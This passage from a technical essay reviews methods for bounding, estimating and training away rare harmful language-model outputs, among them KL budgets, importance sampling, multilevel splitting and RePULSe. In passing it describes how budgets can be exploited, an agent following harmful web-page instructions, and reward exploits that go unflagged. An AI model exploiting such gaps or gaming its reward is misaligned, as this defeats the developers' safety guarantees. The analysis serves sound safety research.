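Enforcing a divergence budget ensures that the model stays within it, but this doesn't help if the budget is too large. He and colleagues tested limits from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. Even the smallest budget would allow a one-in-a-million behaviour to become certain. The method did reduce copying in their experiments, but the reductions were much larger than the KL certificate guarantees and came from how the method treats memorised text.

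To keep every event within a factor of 1,000 over 400 tokens, a developer would have to limit each token to 0.017 nats, or a 1.7% increase in probability. With 0.05 nats per token, Mironov's tighter formula would limit the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ after 400 tokens, compared with 49% from simple addition. But the formula requires fixed limits on both rises and falls in probability. Clipping limits only rises, and banking removes the fixed limit by letting the system save nearly all of its 20 nats and use them on one token. With banking, an agent's allowance would be largest late in a long session of routine work, when it could be deciding whether to run a destructive command.

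To use this method, a developer must already have a trusted model. As He and colleagues point out, their guarantee has legal relevance only if that model is free of copyrighted material, and famous quotations can enter open datasets through blogs and forums. They also exclude cases where the protected text is in the prompt. For an agent, the corresponding problem is a web page that contains harmful instructions. The trusted model might follow them too, in which case the system could follow them while staying close to the trusted model.

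### Estimating the probability of a named event

A developer worried about one particular event can try to estimate its probability directly. If the developer only counts occurrences, 65,536 samples without a hit show only that the probability is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, by the 3/N rule. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether methods that use the model's internals can do better with the same number of runs.

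The researchers simplified the problem so that they could check the answers. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the input is random. Each method estimates the share of random inputs on which the model outputs a chosen target token. The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each combination, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs and selected 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding a one-in-ten-million event. Even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the measured probabilities used to check the methods are uncertain by about half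 at the bottom of the range.

Some methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, drawing them from a distribution that makes the event more likely and reweighting the hits to compensate. Suppose the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the new distribution raises this to 10%. The hits then have an average weight of 10⁻⁷, and 65,536 runs give about 6,500 of them, plenty for an accurate estimate.

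The hard part is finding such a distribution. There are two methods. The simpler one uses the model's gradients to make input tokens that help produce the target token more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together. The distribution it is designed to sample from has the same exponential form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with inputs in place of outputs and the target token's score as the reward.

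The other group extrapolates from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes its output from. A simple version measures the gap between the highest score and the target token's score, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and calculates the probability that it falls to zero or below. If the average gap is 12 points and the standard deviation is 2, the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. But a standard deviation of 2.2 would make the estimate 25 times higher. Any forecast from a small test to a large deployment has this weakness, because it depends on the shape of a tail where the test has no data.

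The more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, so 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose an event requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The method would estimate the event's probability as one in 100 million, even if no real sample contained both values. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two values never occur together, to one in 10,000, if they always do.

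Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling generally gave better estimates than extrapolation, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. They still consider extrapolation promising because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that trigger the event. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, which is the failure that matters most in a safety test. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate would also be much like ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

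### Which errors matter

The ranking depends on how one scores a wrong estimate. With m for the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the loss

m − ln m − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer testing a real model wouldn't know those probabilities.

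Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q, it adds up

|t − q| × (t + ε)^(−a)

over all values t between q and the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and the exponent a sets the balance between the two kinds of error. When ε is negligible, a = 1.5 treats estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low equally, while a = 2 gives the earlier loss, which makes the low estimate almost five times as costly. A further setting can give extra weight to the rarest events.

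They also introduce an estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, a standard technique for rare events. It starts with a population of activations and ranks them by how close the model is to producing the target token. It discards those below a threshold, copies the survivors to refill the population, and moves the copies slightly at random so that they differ. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If a tenth survives in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, though each round only required estimating a probability of one in ten.

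The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's real activations, so errors in the fit carry over to the estimate. These errors can also compound. If the fit made each of the nine shares 20% too high, the estimate would be about five times too high.

Parulekar and Liu tested targets with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, again in small transformers. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, their method did better than the strongest earlier one in the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. They conclude that it may be preferable for a conservative safety audit. But it can still underestimate the probability of a particular event. Unlike counting, neither method gives an upper limit with a known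 confidence level.

These methods require an exact test for the event, access to the model's internals and a precise description of the input distribution. These are easy to provide when the event is a single token and the inputs are random strings. They are much harder to provide for an agent that deletes files after a long exchange with a user, since nobody can write down the distribution of such exchanges. An estimate also holds only for the chosen distribution, so it may not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker.

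If researchers can extend the methods to whole replies sampled from a model, they could also use them to estimate q, the event's probability under the reference model, which every certificate needs. An error in q would matter more for some certificates than for others. With a max-divergence budget, an estimate of q that is ten times too low makes the limit ten times too low. With a KL budget of 1 nat, correcting q from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ raises the limit only from 5.9% to 6.8%.

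### Training against rare bad outputs

Developers can try to use training to lower a bad output's probability instead of measuring it. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy produces one, so it becomes inefficient as bad outputs become rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad outputs.

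The second model, the proposal, learns to imitate a target distribution:

target probability of y ∝ P(y) × exp(−b · r(y))

where r(y) is the reward and b sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. This is exponential reweighting with the sign reversed. If a type of output has a probability of one in 100,000 and a reward ten points below everything else, it makes up 99.98% of the target when b = 2. The factor P(y) directs effort towards the bad outputs that the policy is still most likely to produce. At each step, RePULSe makes an ordinary reinforcement learning update and also lowers the policy's probability of the outputs that the proposal found, weighting them to correct for differences between the proposal and the target.

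Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe where they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. A small model, DistilGPT2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Without a KL penalty, standard methods quickly reduced the probability of bad completions but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward.

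The researchers then added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 10 and measured return, which is the reward minus the penalty. At similar returns, RePULSe produced bad completions less often than reinforcement learning that subtracts extra reward for them. With coefficients of 0.1 and 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty.

Under a KL penalty, if the reference model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy with the highest return, so eliminating them must lower the return. But the necessary loss can be tiny. Suppose that a bad output has a base probability of one in 1,000 and a reward ten points below the rest, and that the penalty coefficient is 10. The optimal policy still produces it about 0.037% of the time, and the formula for that policy implies that removing it completely lowers the return by only about 0.004. The KL penalty therefore does little to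 explain why rare bad outputs survive. More likely, they survive because training seldom samples them and because changes to the network have side effects on other outputs.

Two larger experiments used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens. The researchers trained them on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful replies, with KL coefficients of 0.2 and 2. A reply counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a very low threshold. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between return and the share of bad replies in both experiments, although for the smaller model it did so only at lower rates of bad replies. RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the other methods, to offset the extra compute needed to run its proposal.

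The tests used 50,000 replies from each trained version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one, which is too few to measure very rare failures. Even if no replies were bad, this would only show that the probability of a bad reply was below about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller model and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the larger one. The researchers also searched for short strings that would provoke a bad reply when added to a prompt. These attacks appeared to succeed less often against RePULSe, but the test covered only ten prompts.

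RePULSe may work less well on models that are already fairly safe. Its proposal learns from the bad outputs it finds, and a fairly safe model produces few for it to start from. In the smaller experiment, it drew about 200,000 outputs during training. A one-in-a-billion failure has a 0.02% chance of appearing in that many outputs from the original model, so the proposal would have to find it by first learning from more common, less serious failures. Zhao and colleagues found that targeting everything below a reward threshold worked worse than the exponential formula, probably because a threshold gives no guidance when no samples fall below it. They also warn that the proposal is itself a model trained to behave badly, and that a capable version could do harm if it leaked.

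RePULSe needs no trusted model, and removing a rare output uses almost none of a KL budget, but developers must already have a reward that gives the bad outputs low scores. RePULSe therefore does nothing about an exploit that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The proposal targets low-reward outputs, so it would miss the exploit, while the ordinary part of the update would continue to make the exploit more common. To use RePULSe against such an exploit, developers would need a separate test that identifies it, and they could then correct the reward as well.
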